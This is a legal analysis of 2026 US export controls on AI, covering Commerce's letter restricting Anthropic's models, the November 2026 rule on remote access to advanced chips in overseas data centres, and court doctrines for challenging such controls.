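Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter rested on two provisions. Section 4817 of ECRA, on emerging and foundational technologies, allows interim controls while the government prepares permanent ones. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when it finds an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military-intelligence users. A Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), cites an export-control expert who said that Commerce had never used the emerging-technology power before.

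Anthropic's customers send requests to its models over the internet and get answers back, without receiving a copy of the models. BIS had concluded in its 2014 opinion that this kind of arrangement involved no export. In his letter, Lutnick instead treated remote access as a "release", ECRA's word for giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign person. BIS had not withdrawn its earlier opinions, which were still on its website.

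To support this view, the government would need to identify the technology that users receive. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities:

- The model's weights fit the definition of technology best, but they stay on the servers. Controlling them would affect foreign employees with access to them, not ordinary users.
- The model's answers might count as technology if they help someone develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. But most answers have nothing to do with such items, so this argument supports a ban on all use only if the safeguards are too weak to block the dangerous ones.
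- Access to the running model is what the letter restricted, but export controls have not traditionally covered it.

Mayer Brown adds that Commerce did not say which controlled items the models were necessary for, although ECRA defines technology by what it is necessary for. *Why Commerce's Anthropic export letter may be legally flawed* (Phillips-Robins, 2026) argues that there was no export for Commerce to restrict.

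Another problem is that section 744.22 concerns the military intelligence services of particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner. The government could answer that those services can reach a model on the open internet through a customer anywhere. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026).

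The letter is a weak precedent for chip rentals. ECRA's definition of release covers only technology and source code, and a chip is a commodity. A customer who rents one over the internet can use it without learning how it works. A court that rejected the theory for AI models would almost certainly reject it for chips, and it could reject the theory for chips even if it accepted it for models.

### When guidance is a rule in substance

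An agency cannot avoid rulemaking just by calling a document guidance. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), the federal appeals court in Washington set aside an EPA guidance document because the agency treated it as binding but had not followed rulemaking procedures. Courts look mainly at whether the document leaves officials and companies free to depart from it.

This argument is much less useful against BIS. Even if a court found that the May 2025 statement was really a rule, BIS could reply that ECRA let it issue one without public comment. The difference between a rule and guidance would matter more in an enforcement case, because BIS could not punish a company for ignoring the statement and would have to prove a violation of part 744, including what the company knew.

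The court might also give BIS's interpretation little weight. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court held that judges may defer to an agency's reading of its own regulation only if the text is genuinely ambiguous, and should not defer if a new reading would unfairly surprise the people it affects. A cloud company could point to the advisory opinions it had relied on for years.

The Congressional Review Act uses a broader test. GAO has found that letters setting out the Federal Reserve's expectations had a substantial effect on banks because they shaped how the banks operated. By that reasoning, BIS probably had to send its May 2025 statement to Congress as a rule, since BIS used it to tell a whole industry which customers to investigate. The May 2026 guidance is less clearly a rule because it mostly restated an existing duty.

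The June letter almost certainly falls outside the act, because Commerce addressed it to a single company about that company's own models. Members of Congress therefore could not use the fast-track procedure to overturn it, even though it shut down two products worldwide. If BIS sent the same letter to every company in an industry, GAO might consider the letters a general rule, but Congress would first have to find out about them.

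### Why recipients seldom sue

Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge after the government imposed a licence requirement on its H20 chip by notice in April 2025. It lobbied instead of suing, and in July it announced that officials had promised to grant licences. An exporter of advanced technology needs many decisions from BIS over the years, and suing over one letter could make the other decisions harder to get.

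When the letter arrived, Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. But Anthropic had also filed confidentially to go public and needed its best models back quickly. It complied within hours and began negotiating. A judge might have blocked the letter within days, as happened with the TikTok bans, but ECRA restricts ordinary suits under the APA, and courts are reluctant to question national security findings. Ignoring the letter and raising these arguments as a defence would have put the company and its executives at risk of prosecution.

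Letters can also influence companies that never receive one, and those companies have no letter to challenge in court. On 26 June another AI developer released its newest models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the President's voluntary process for sharing new models.

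Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued in Washington on 23 June to challenge the June letter (The Next Web, 2026). The American company had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA and IEEPA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick had not forbidden Anthropic to serve Americans, so the government could argue that Anthropic had caused much of the harm by switching the model off for everyone. But in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court allowed a suit over harm caused by other people's predictable reactions to a government decision.

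Commerce lifted the restrictions about a week after Legion sued, so the government could argue that there was nothing left to decide. Legion could answer with *FBI v. Fikre* (2024). In that case, the government took a man off its no-fly list during his lawsuit, and the Supreme Court let the suit continue because the government had not shown that it would not put him back on the list for the same reasons. Lutnick had expressly kept the option of restricting Anthropic's models again.

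## The remote access rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, BIS was not enforcing any regulation against ordinary commercial rentals of AI chips abroad to Chinese companies. The interim final rule that took effect on 19 November covers many of these rentals. Its main provision, the new § 744.24 of the EAR, is an end-use control on chips bound for data centres that serve Chinese companies. Following an executive order, BIS uses the term "super intelligence" in the rule instead of "artificial intelligence".

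### What § 744.24 requires

A company needs a licence to export or reexport an advanced AI chip, or to transfer it within a foreign country, if it knows the chip will be used in a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies from Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China. A company is from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. The same requirement applies to servers that contain the chips and to related software and technology.

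"Knowledge" again includes awareness of a high probability. According to Morrison Foerster, only the company's knowledge at the time of the transaction counts, so a seller does not violate the rule if its customer unexpectedly takes on Chinese tenants a year later.

The data centre's location matters much less than the customer's headquarters. The rule targets data centres in places like Malaysia or Japan that serve customers headquartered in countries under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, described it instead as a restriction on data centres in the embargoed countries, but exports to those countries already needed a licence.

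Under BIS's May 2025 policy statement, a company needed a licence only if it knew that the customer's model would serve a weapons or military-intelligence purpose. Section 744.24 has no such condition. BIS argues that anyone with this much computing power could train and run models that support cyber-espionage or weapons development. The rule therefore covers chips that run a finished model as well as chips that train one, and BIS does not have to prove what a particular customer plans to do.

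The control covers indirect access, so a provider cannot avoid it by renting to a reseller that it knows will serve Chinese companies. BIS also expects data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly and find out whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls them, even through other companies. These checks go further than the licence requirement, which depends on headquarters. A start-up that has moved from Beijing to Singapore and has Chinese shareholders but no Chinese parent company would seem to fall outside the licence requirement, but its provider would have to investigate to find that out.

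A foreign-made product that contains only a small share of controlled US content is normally not subject to the EAR. Morrison Foerster explains that sellers also lose this "de minimis" exemption when they know that the chips inside a product are for a data centre covered by § 744.24.

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or posts that an online shop or social network shows each user, because it thinks they do not pose the same security threat. ByteDance could therefore rent any number of chips abroad to choose videos for TikTok's users, but it could need a licence to train a chatbot on the same chips. A provider may find it hard to tell these uses apart, because it often cannot see what software its customers run, and a customer can switch a cluster from one use to the other without moving hardware.

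BIS will review applications case by case, whereas it presumes it will refuse applications to sell the same chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in a third country. A Chinese company therefore has a better chance of getting approval to rent B200 chips in Japan than to buy them there.

### How many chips exceed the threshold

To find a chip's TPP, a seller multiplies its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's published speeds give these results:

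| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 989.5 trillion | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 2,250 trillion | 36,000 | 334 |

These chips usually come in servers of eight, so the threshold is equivalent to about 95 H200 servers or 42 B200 servers. Aolani's planned cluster of 36,000 B200s for ByteDance would be more than a hundred times the threshold. Aolani's earlier hardware, worth about $100 million, was probably above it too. A server with eight H100s, which have the same TPP as H200s, costs roughly $300,000, so $100 million would buy about 2,700 chips.

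A customer just below the threshold could still train a model like DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, which matches the H200's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, so the same run would take about five months on 757 such chips. TPP measures a cluster's speed, not its total computation, so the customer could run the cluster for as long as it liked. But a cluster of this size is too small for the largest models. At 40 percent of its rated speed, it would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have applied.

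BIS adds up computing power across "linked data centers", so a provider cannot stay below the threshold just by dividing a customer's chips between buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

It is less clear whether a provider must also add together the computing power that different customers rent. In explaining the rule, BIS refers in one place to access for "an entity" and in another to computing supplied to "companies". If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rented 100 H200s in one data centre, none would come near the threshold alone, but together they would exceed it. A cautious provider would count them together. Morrison Foerster considers the threshold and the method of adding up computing power key issues for companies to raise in their comments.

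The rule may affect training more than the use of finished models. Developers usually train a large model on one tightly connected cluster but can serve its users from many small, separate ones, each below the threshold. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the chip research firm SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to do more training in China and run their models overseas. The firm may expect this because serving users is easier to split across small clusters.

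### A Chinese customer who arrives after delivery

Suppose a Japanese company buys 2,000 H200s for a data centre in Osaka and plans to rent them to Japanese customers. The seller knows of no Chinese customers and does not need a licence.

Three months later, the company rents 500 of the chips to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese AI developer. The customer counts as Chinese because of its parent, but 500 chips provide only 7.9 million TPP, so the rental doesn't need a licence.

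The customer then asks for 300 more chips, which would bring the total to 800 chips, or 12.7 million TPP. BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer, although no chip moves. The first seller has done nothing wrong, but the data centre's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must get a licence. Morrison Foerster notes that the person holding the chips need not have been a party to the original export, so the requirement also applies to a company that bought them second-hand.

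If BIS grants the licence, the Japanese company may have trouble ordering another 1,000 chips for a local hospital. Section 744.24 depends on the data centre where the chips will be used, and that data centre now provides more than the threshold to a Chinese company, so a seller that knows this would apparently need a licence for the hospital's chips too. The company could put them in a separate data centre in Tokyo, but if it linked the two sites, it might have to count them as one. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to assess whether to separate the computing they provide to Chinese companies from the rest.

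### Why renting is still not an export

BIS requires a licence to send the chip to the data centre, or to change its use once it is there, because of remote access. The customer does not need a licence to log in, so some summaries, including AIAIAI.FYI's, overstate the rule when they say that BIS now treats remote access as an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule does not entirely overturn BIS's earlier position on cloud computing but "materially narrows the scope of the carve-out".

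This gives the rule a firm basis in statute when a shipment is involved. Delivering a server to Malaysia is an export or a reexport on any reading of ECRA, and BIS has long required licences based on how an item will be used. In October 2022, for example, it required them for many items destined for supercomputers in China.

The requirement is harder to defend when the chips are already in place. BIS must then rely on ECRA's definition of an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within one foreign country. BIS can argue that a server that used to process a Japanese bank's records has a new end use if it now trains a Chinese company's model. The data centre's operator could answer that it used the server for commercial cloud computing in both cases, and that BIS's advisory opinions treated cloud customers as buyers of a service. On BIS's reading, a large cloud company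 might change the end use of its chips thousands of times a day, though few of those changes would need a licence.

BIS's argument is still stronger than the one Lutnick used against Anthropic in June, because Congress expressly defined an in-country transfer to include changes in end use.

### Chips in American data centres

The rule almost certainly does not cover chips in the United States. BIS refers to "overseas data centers" in its summary but to data centres "wherever located" in its longer explanation. The words "wherever located" cannot extend the control beyond exports, reexports and in-country transfers, none of which covers shipping a chip from Taiwan to Virginia or renting a chip in Virginia to a new customer.

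Section 744.24 would therefore not apply if ByteDance rented 10,000 B200s in Virginia. The provider would still have to comply with sanctions and section 744.6, but it would not have to report the rental, because Commerce never finished its customer-identification rule.

The phrase "wherever located" might matter to a cloud company with linked data centres in several countries. If it rented chips in Virginia to a Chinese company and wanted to send more chips to a linked site in Japan, BIS might count the computing power in Virginia towards the threshold.

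### The licence requirement for five countries

BIS also requires a licence for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. It considers the risk of chips being diverted from these countries higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

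Aolani would therefore need a licence for its planned B200s even if it stopped serving ByteDance. Companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the seller files certain reports. BIS says the exemption applies only to the five-country requirement, so an American cloud company in Malaysia would still need a licence under § 744.24 for chips in a data centre that serves Chinese companies above the threshold.

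### Eighteen months of drafting

On 13 May 2025 Commerce promised a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule, and BIS filed the new rule 552 days later. Officials did most of the work in private. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported on a draft that would have required licences for shipments to Malaysia and Thailand, both of which are on the final list of five. Later, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* described a reduced version of the AI Diffusion Rule that officials might share with industry as soon as September. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two people familiar with the process and suggested the rule could help the department counter criticism.

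Much of that criticism concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. Investigators suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. A week before the rule came out, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for SemiAnalysis, reports that he was back in the job by 4 December.

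Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly criticized Commerce for acting late against Megaspeed. Commerce and the Justice Department replied in a joint statement that Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024 and requested records from Nvidia in May 2025, and that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. Trump acknowledged the tension between Treasury and Commerce and suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

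BIS filed the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. The agency again relied on ECRA's exemption from notice and comment, so companies had to comply with most of the rule three days after seeing the text.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2025 | Commerce promises a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule |
| 16 November 2026 | BIS files the new rule |
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect |
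| 21 December 2026 | Grace period ends for qualifying shipments already on their way |
| 19 January 2027 | Comment period ends |
| 17 February 2027 | Deadline for existing providers to obtain licences |

### Data centres that already had Chinese customers

A data centre that was already providing more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies has 90 days to obtain a licence to continue, or it will "face future export restrictions". Applying within the 90 days is not enough. Under Executive Order 12981, issued in 1995, agencies have up to 90 days to decide a licence application or refer it to the President, and that period can be paused while they wait for more information. A provider that applied on the first day could therefore still be waiting at the deadline.

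It is hard to say what such a licence would authorise. If the chips arrived lawfully in 2025 and the same customer has used them ever since, nobody is exporting them and their use has not changed, so there is no obvious transaction for BIS to license under ECRA. The wording of the threat may reflect this problem. BIS could penalise continued service if it were itself an unlicensed transfer, but the provision mentions only restrictions on future exports.

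BIS could still make that threat effective. It could put the provider on the Entity List or send "is informed" letters to the provider's suppliers. In the five countries with the new destination-based requirement, it could refuse licences for more chips. Aolani needs such a licence for its planned expansion, so it has a strong reason to comply even if it doubts that BIS can require a licence for its existing service.

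For some companies, the more serious question is whether their earlier deployments were lawful. BIS describes the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls", and notes that a licence was already required to ship advanced chips "for" companies with headquarters or parents in the listed countries. A prosecutor could argue that a provider who bought racks specifically to fulfil a contract with ByteDance had bought them "for" ByteDance, even though the provider owned them. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable.

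There are several answers to this. BIS's 2009 opinion put rentals outside the EAR, and its May 2025 statement was tied to weapons and military-intelligence purposes. If the older requirement had already covered rentals, BIS would hardly have needed § 744.24 to restrict them. BIS also writes that it is imposing the new restrictions "through this rule". In *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an agency cannot make retroactive rules unless Congress has clearly authorised them. BIS can therefore change what providers must do from now on, but it would struggle to use the new rule to make an old shipment unlawful.

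BIS's May 2026 guidance had let data centre operators keep using their chips for the time being, but Greenberg Traurig noted that the guidance also referred companies to the procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations. A provider that now applies for a licence must decide how much to tell BIS about its past customers and suppliers.

### A rule that BIS did not write

BIS (2026) announced in a press release that the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, who said he had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS may have included the statement to assign credit or responsibility after the public dispute between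 Bessent and Lutnick.

It also lets challengers argue that Commerce merely published a decision made elsewhere. Under ECRA, the Commerce Secretary runs export controls on the President's behalf, consulting the State, Defense and Energy Departments and other agencies as appropriate. Congress therefore expected other departments to take part but gave the decisions to Commerce.

The government would have a good answer, because the President holds the underlying power and can tell Commerce how to use it. Agencies often draft rules together, and BIS adopted this one under its own name and docket number. The press release alone does not show that Commerce officials failed to make their own decision.

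The statement could cause more trouble when BIS has to interpret the rule. Companies will ask its staff what counts as a linked data centre or a recommender system. Courts that defer to an agency under *Kisor* do so partly because of its expertise, and a company could argue that BIS deserves less deference on the meaning of a text that other officials wrote.

### Early reactions

Members of Congress who support tighter controls welcomed the rule. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, called it "an important step in keeping chips out of ill-intentioned hands" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). But legislators did not consider the matter settled. The House had already passed a bill on remote access, and ABC News lists Senate proposals to let Congress review licences for chip sales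 to China and to have Commerce track where chips go.

Nvidia began restricting rentals before BIS acted. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on 9 November that the company's cloud partners faced a quota of 51 percent non-Chinese business. If the quota applied to capacity, a partner with 10,000 H200s could still have rented 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, more than six times the new threshold. After BIS released the rule, Nvidia warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits, according to *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026).

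AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule. The rule was probably not the only cause, because Nvidia's quota and the Megaspeed investigation affected the same companies in the same weeks. Nanos and colleagues write that suppliers and investors were also pulling back from business connected with China.

Some of the hardware may be moving to other buyers. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that a seller called GPU Mart attributed a surge in sales of Nvidia's B300 chips to the rule. A vendor in Shenzhen said that he also sold to Russians and Iranians. Sellers benefit from telling buyers that supplies have suddenly become available, so this is weak evidence of the rule's effect. The risk is still plausible, because a data centre that can no longer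 rent its chips to Chinese companies may sell them, and BIS would find scattered second-hand chips harder to track than a cluster in a known building.

BIS also warned that countries that "tolerate evasion" could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the export control system. ECRA mainly covers exports, so the government would probably need another legal basis to restrict imports.

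Two of the five countries had taken some action before the rule. Malaysia has required a permit for exporting or transshipping advanced American AI chips since July 2025. Singapore's government confirmed in November 2026 that it had investigated Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia. Both measures concern the movement of hardware, and neither would stop a Malaysian data centre from renting chips to a Chinese company over the internet.

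## Suing over export controls: Esquel and FedEx

A company that objects to a federal rule usually sues under the APA. A court can set the rule aside if the agency exceeded its authority, skipped a required step, ignored important evidence or failed to explain its decision. TikTok won its second injunction partly because Commerce had probably failed to consider alternatives to a ban.

Companies cannot bring this kind of suit against the remote access rule. Section 4821 of ECRA exempts "functions exercised" under the statute from the APA's provisions on court review, with narrow exceptions. The Export Control Act of 1949, the first comprehensive system of peacetime export controls, had a similar exemption. A challenger therefore cannot ask a judge to strike down the rule because BIS underestimated its cost or poorly explained why it departed from its 2009 opinion on cloud computing.

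Companies can still challenge BIS in court in three ways. They can argue that it plainly exceeded its statutory powers (an "ultra vires" claim) or that it violated the Constitution. They can also wait until the government tries to punish them for breaking a rule, and argue in their defence that the rule is invalid. In July 2022 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, decided two ultra vires cases about ECRA.

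### FedEx and its customers' parcels

FedEx carries about 15 million packages a day, and BIS holds it responsible if it delivers any without a required export licence, even unknowingly. In 2011 BIS charged the company with six violations over shipments to Syria, the United Arab Emirates and China, and FedEx paid $370,000 to settle. In 2017 BIS charged it with 53 more. FedEx had delivered aircraft parts and equipment to a French company and a Pakistani nuclear research institute, both of which had been on the Entity List for years. According to BIS, FedEx's screening software flagged a recipient only if its name exactly matched the full name on the list, even when its address matched the listed one. FedEx paid $500,000 and agreed to outside audits.

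FedEx sued in June 2019, arguing that BIS could penalise it only for violations it knew about. ECRA forbids anyone to "cause or aid, abet" a violation, and FedEx said that aiding and abetting had always required knowledge under the common law. It also argued that liability without knowledge violated its Fifth Amendment right to due process. Judge John Bates dismissed both claims in *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020), and FedEx appealed only the statutory claim.

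On appeal, Judge Patricia Millett (2022), in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce*, set out three conditions for an ultra vires claim:

- Congress has not expressly barred every kind of court review.
- The company has no other procedure for getting its claim reviewed.
- The agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition in the statute that is "clear and mandatory".

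By then the government no longer disputed the first two. ECRA mentions only APA review, so it does not bar every kind.

The third condition is very hard to meet. The standard example is *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958). A labour statute barred the National Labor Relations Board from putting professional employees in the same bargaining unit as other workers unless most of the professionals voted for it. The board combined the two groups without a vote, and in the Supreme Court it did not deny that it had exceeded its powers.

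FedEx asked for an easier test, arguing that Congress had ruled out only APA review. Millett refused, because the easier test would have allowed much the same suit that Congress had barred. A company must show that the agency "plainly and openly crossed a congressionally drawn line in the sand".

Millett found no such line. Congress had required wilfulness for export crimes and knowledge or intent for some civil violations, but had mentioned neither for aiding and abetting. It had also told Commerce to consider culpability when setting penalties. BIS had removed the word "knowingly" from its regulation decades earlier, and Congress kept the regulation in force when it passed ECRA. In 1993 the same court had approved strict liability for "causing" a violation, a word that appears next to "aid" in the regulation. Millett also wrote that courts owe the executive branch special deference on national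 security and foreign policy.

FedEx also argued that it had no fair notice of BIS's interpretation. The court answered that BIS had charged the company on that basis twice before (Export Compliance Daily 2022).

FedEx argued in a footnote to its brief that an unlawful act is not a "function" under ECRA, so the bar on APA review does not apply to it. Millett answered that this was the ultra vires claim in another form, and that FedEx had forfeited the argument by making it only in a footnote. A later challenger could develop the argument properly, but it would probably still fail because it repeats the ultra vires claim.

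### A spinning mill in Xinjiang

On 22 July 2020 BIS added Changji Esquel Textile and ten other Chinese companies to the Entity List. Changji runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, where the US government has found that China imprisons Uyghurs and subjects them to forced labour. BIS concluded that Changji used forced labour by members of Muslim minority groups. The company denied this and asked to come off the list. In July 2021 it sued and requested a preliminary injunction, according to midpage's summary of *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*.

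Changji mainly argued that Congress had not allowed BIS to list companies for violating human rights. ECRA requires the Commerce Secretary to keep a list of foreign persons who threaten the United States "pursuant to the policy set forth in section 4811(2)(A)". That provision covers weapons proliferation, terrorism, dangerous military programmes and attacks on critical infrastructure. Human rights appear separately, in section 4811(2)(D).

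In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), Judge Gregory Katsas rejected this reading because another part of ECRA, section 4813(a)(16), lets the Secretary take "any other action as is necessary to carry out this subchapter" unless the law prohibits it. Protecting human rights is one of ECRA's stated purposes, and nothing in the statute forbids listing companies for abuses. Changji's lawyers had also conceded at the hearing that Commerce could probably keep a separate list of human-rights abusers.

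Changji's reading was reasonable, since lawyers often infer that when Congress names some grounds for using a power, it meant to exclude others. Katsas replied that such inferences can settle a close case but cannot create the clear prohibition that an ultra vires claim requires.

Changji also cited a pending bill as evidence that the existing law did not cover serious human rights abuses. Both houses of Congress had passed versions of the bill that would add such abuses to section 4811(2)(A). Katsas answered that Congress might just want to settle the dispute, and that courts do not use later bills to interpret an earlier statute. A cloud company would face the same answer if it cited the Remote Access Security Act as evidence that ECRA does not already cover remote access.

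Changji also claimed that BIS had broken its own regulation, which requires "specific and articulable facts" for a listing. Katsas doubted that an ultra vires suit could be based on a regulation, since such suits are meant to enforce limits set by Congress. His reasoning could also affect companies that apply for licences under the November 2026 rule. BIS has promised to review their applications case by case, but if it refused every one, they might be unable to enforce that promise in court.

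| | FedEx | Changji Esquel |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit | June 2019 | July 2021 |
| District court opinion | 10 September 2020 | 4 November 2021 |
| Appeals court hearing | 5 November 2021 | 25 April 2022 |
| Appeals court ruling | 8 July 2022 | 19 July 2022 |
| Time from lawsuit to appeals ruling | about three years | about one year |

Changji's case went faster because Changji was appealing the denial of a preliminary injunction rather than a final judgment. Even so, the company had been on the Entity List for almost two years when it lost the appeal.

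### The Supreme Court narrows the exception

In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court endorsed the D.C. Circuit's strict approach. Texas and a local landowner wanted to overturn a licence for storing spent nuclear fuel in West Texas. The statute let only parties to the licensing proceeding sue, and neither had become one. They argued that they could sue anyway because the commission had no power to license the site.

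The Court ruled against them, six to three. Brett Kavanaugh wrote that they had relabeled an ordinary argument about statutory authority as an ultra vires claim. He repeated the D.C. Circuit's comparison of such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate throw in American football that rarely works. He also wrote that an ultra vires claim is unavailable if Congress has provided another adequate way into court.

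The government could use that last point in an export case by arguing that a company should raise its objections at the hearing it gets before it has to pay a penalty for breaking a BIS rule. The company could cite *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), where the Supreme Court said that people do not have to "bet the farm" by violating a rule before they can test it. The company has the better argument, because a company that obeys the rule and loses business never gets a penalty hearing.

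### Whether *Loper Bright* helps

When the D.C. Circuit decided the two cases, courts in ordinary APA suits followed *Chevron*, a 1984 decision that required them to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* in June 2024, and judges must now find the best reading themselves.

Lawyers disagree about whether the end of *Chevron* helps companies that cannot sue under the APA. Chief Justice Roberts relied on section 706 of the APA, which tells courts to decide "all relevant questions of law", and ECRA exempts BIS from that section. The ultra vires test never depended on *Chevron*, and Millett and Katsas both wrote that it was harder on challengers than *Chevron* was. The exemption therefore became more valuable to BIS when *Chevron* ended. A company with the better reading of an ambiguous statute can now win an APA suit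 it might have lost in 2022, but it would still lose an ultra vires suit.

But Roberts also relied on the courts' constitutional duty to say what the law is, which is much older than the APA. So a challenger could argue that judges must decide for themselves what ECRA means, even if they then ask only whether BIS plainly violated it. That argument would help if BIS adopted a reading the text rules out, but not if the text is ambiguous. The challenger could also argue that the extra deference in the FedEx and Esquel opinions is hard to reconcile with *Loper Bright*, at least on questions of what words mean.

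Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, calls the decision a potential threat to BIS but expects courts to keep upholding its broad national-security determinations. She writes about the Entity List, where the main question is whether a company is dangerous, and BIS knows more about that than judges do. Whether renting out a chip counts as a "transfer" is a more ordinary legal question, so BIS has a weaker claim to deference on it. Cremean is also optimistic about BIS's chances, and argues that policymakers drafted ECRA broadly so agencies could interpret it expansively.

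### Constitutional claims and penalty cases

Courts usually assume Congress did not mean to block constitutional claims unless it clearly said so. The most relevant precedent for a Chinese-owned company is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). President Obama had ordered Ralls, which belonged to two Chinese citizens, to sell wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The statute barred review of his decision, but the D.C. Circuit held that the government had violated due process by ordering the sale without showing Ralls the unclassified evidence and letting it respond.

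A challenger to the remote access rule would have trouble using *Ralls*, in which the President had singled out one company. Section 744.24 is a general rule, and due process does not entitle everyone affected by a general rule to a hearing. Foreign companies also generally have no constitutional rights over their operations abroad. If Aolani's ownership is as reported, its best constitutional claim would be weak because its servers are in Malaysia. FedEx is American, but its due process claim still failed in the district court because Bates found that strict liability was a rational way to prevent harmful exports.

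A company the government accuses of breaking the rule would be in a stronger legal position. In a criminal case, the judge must decide what ECRA covers, and the Supreme Court has said it does not defer to the government's reading of criminal laws. If a criminal law remains truly ambiguous, the defendant gets the benefit of the doubt.

In a civil case, BIS must offer the company a formal hearing before an administrative law judge, but a senior BIS official makes the final decision. In 1993, the D.C. Circuit used the APA to review a penalty that BIS had imposed under an older statute. It is less clear how fully a court could review a penalty imposed under ECRA.

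But a company must risk punishment to get this hearing. Export crimes carry up to 20 years in prison. The maximum civil penalty for a violation is about $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For Aolani's planned Malaysian cluster, which would likely cost more than $2.5 billion, that could mean a fine of over $5 billion. BIS could also bar the company from receiving American exports. Most companies would settle, and a settlement can end the legal argument. FedEx, for example, gave up its right to seek judicial review in both of its settlements.

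### How the remote access rule would fare

The rule is safest where a chip has not yet been shipped, and BIS would almost certainly win a challenge there. Sending a chip abroad is an export, and ECRA expressly requires the Secretary to keep a list of dangerous "end-uses" as well as foreign persons. Nothing in ECRA forbids BIS to ask who will use a chip over a network. A challenger could argue that BIS is using shipments as a pretext to regulate cloud services, which Congress left out of ECRA, and that the power to take "any other action" does not help BIS because such an action must still carry out a statute about items. BIS would have even less trouble defending the licence requirement for the five countries, which depends only on where the chip is going.

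The arguments are more evenly balanced when the chips are already in a data centre and the provider takes on a Chinese customer. BIS must then show that the provider has made an in-country transfer by changing the chips' end use or end user.

The customer is probably not a new end user. The EAR define an end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" an item, and a cloud customer never receives the chip. Hogan Lovells illustrates the 2023 licence requirement for companies with Chinese parents with a Chinese-headquartered cloud provider in another country, and treats the provider, not its customers, as the end user. BIS could reply that its January 2026 rule on sales to China already makes sellers list "remote end users", as Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* summarises it. But a phrase in a licensing policy from 2026 is weak evidence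 of what Congress meant in 2018.

A challenger could add that an in-country transfer must take place "within the same foreign country", and that a customer in Beijing is not in the same country as a server in Malaysia. BIS would reply that those words refer to the item's location and distinguish an in-country transfer from a reexport. BIS's reading is more natural, since otherwise no transfer to a company managed from abroad could count as in-country.

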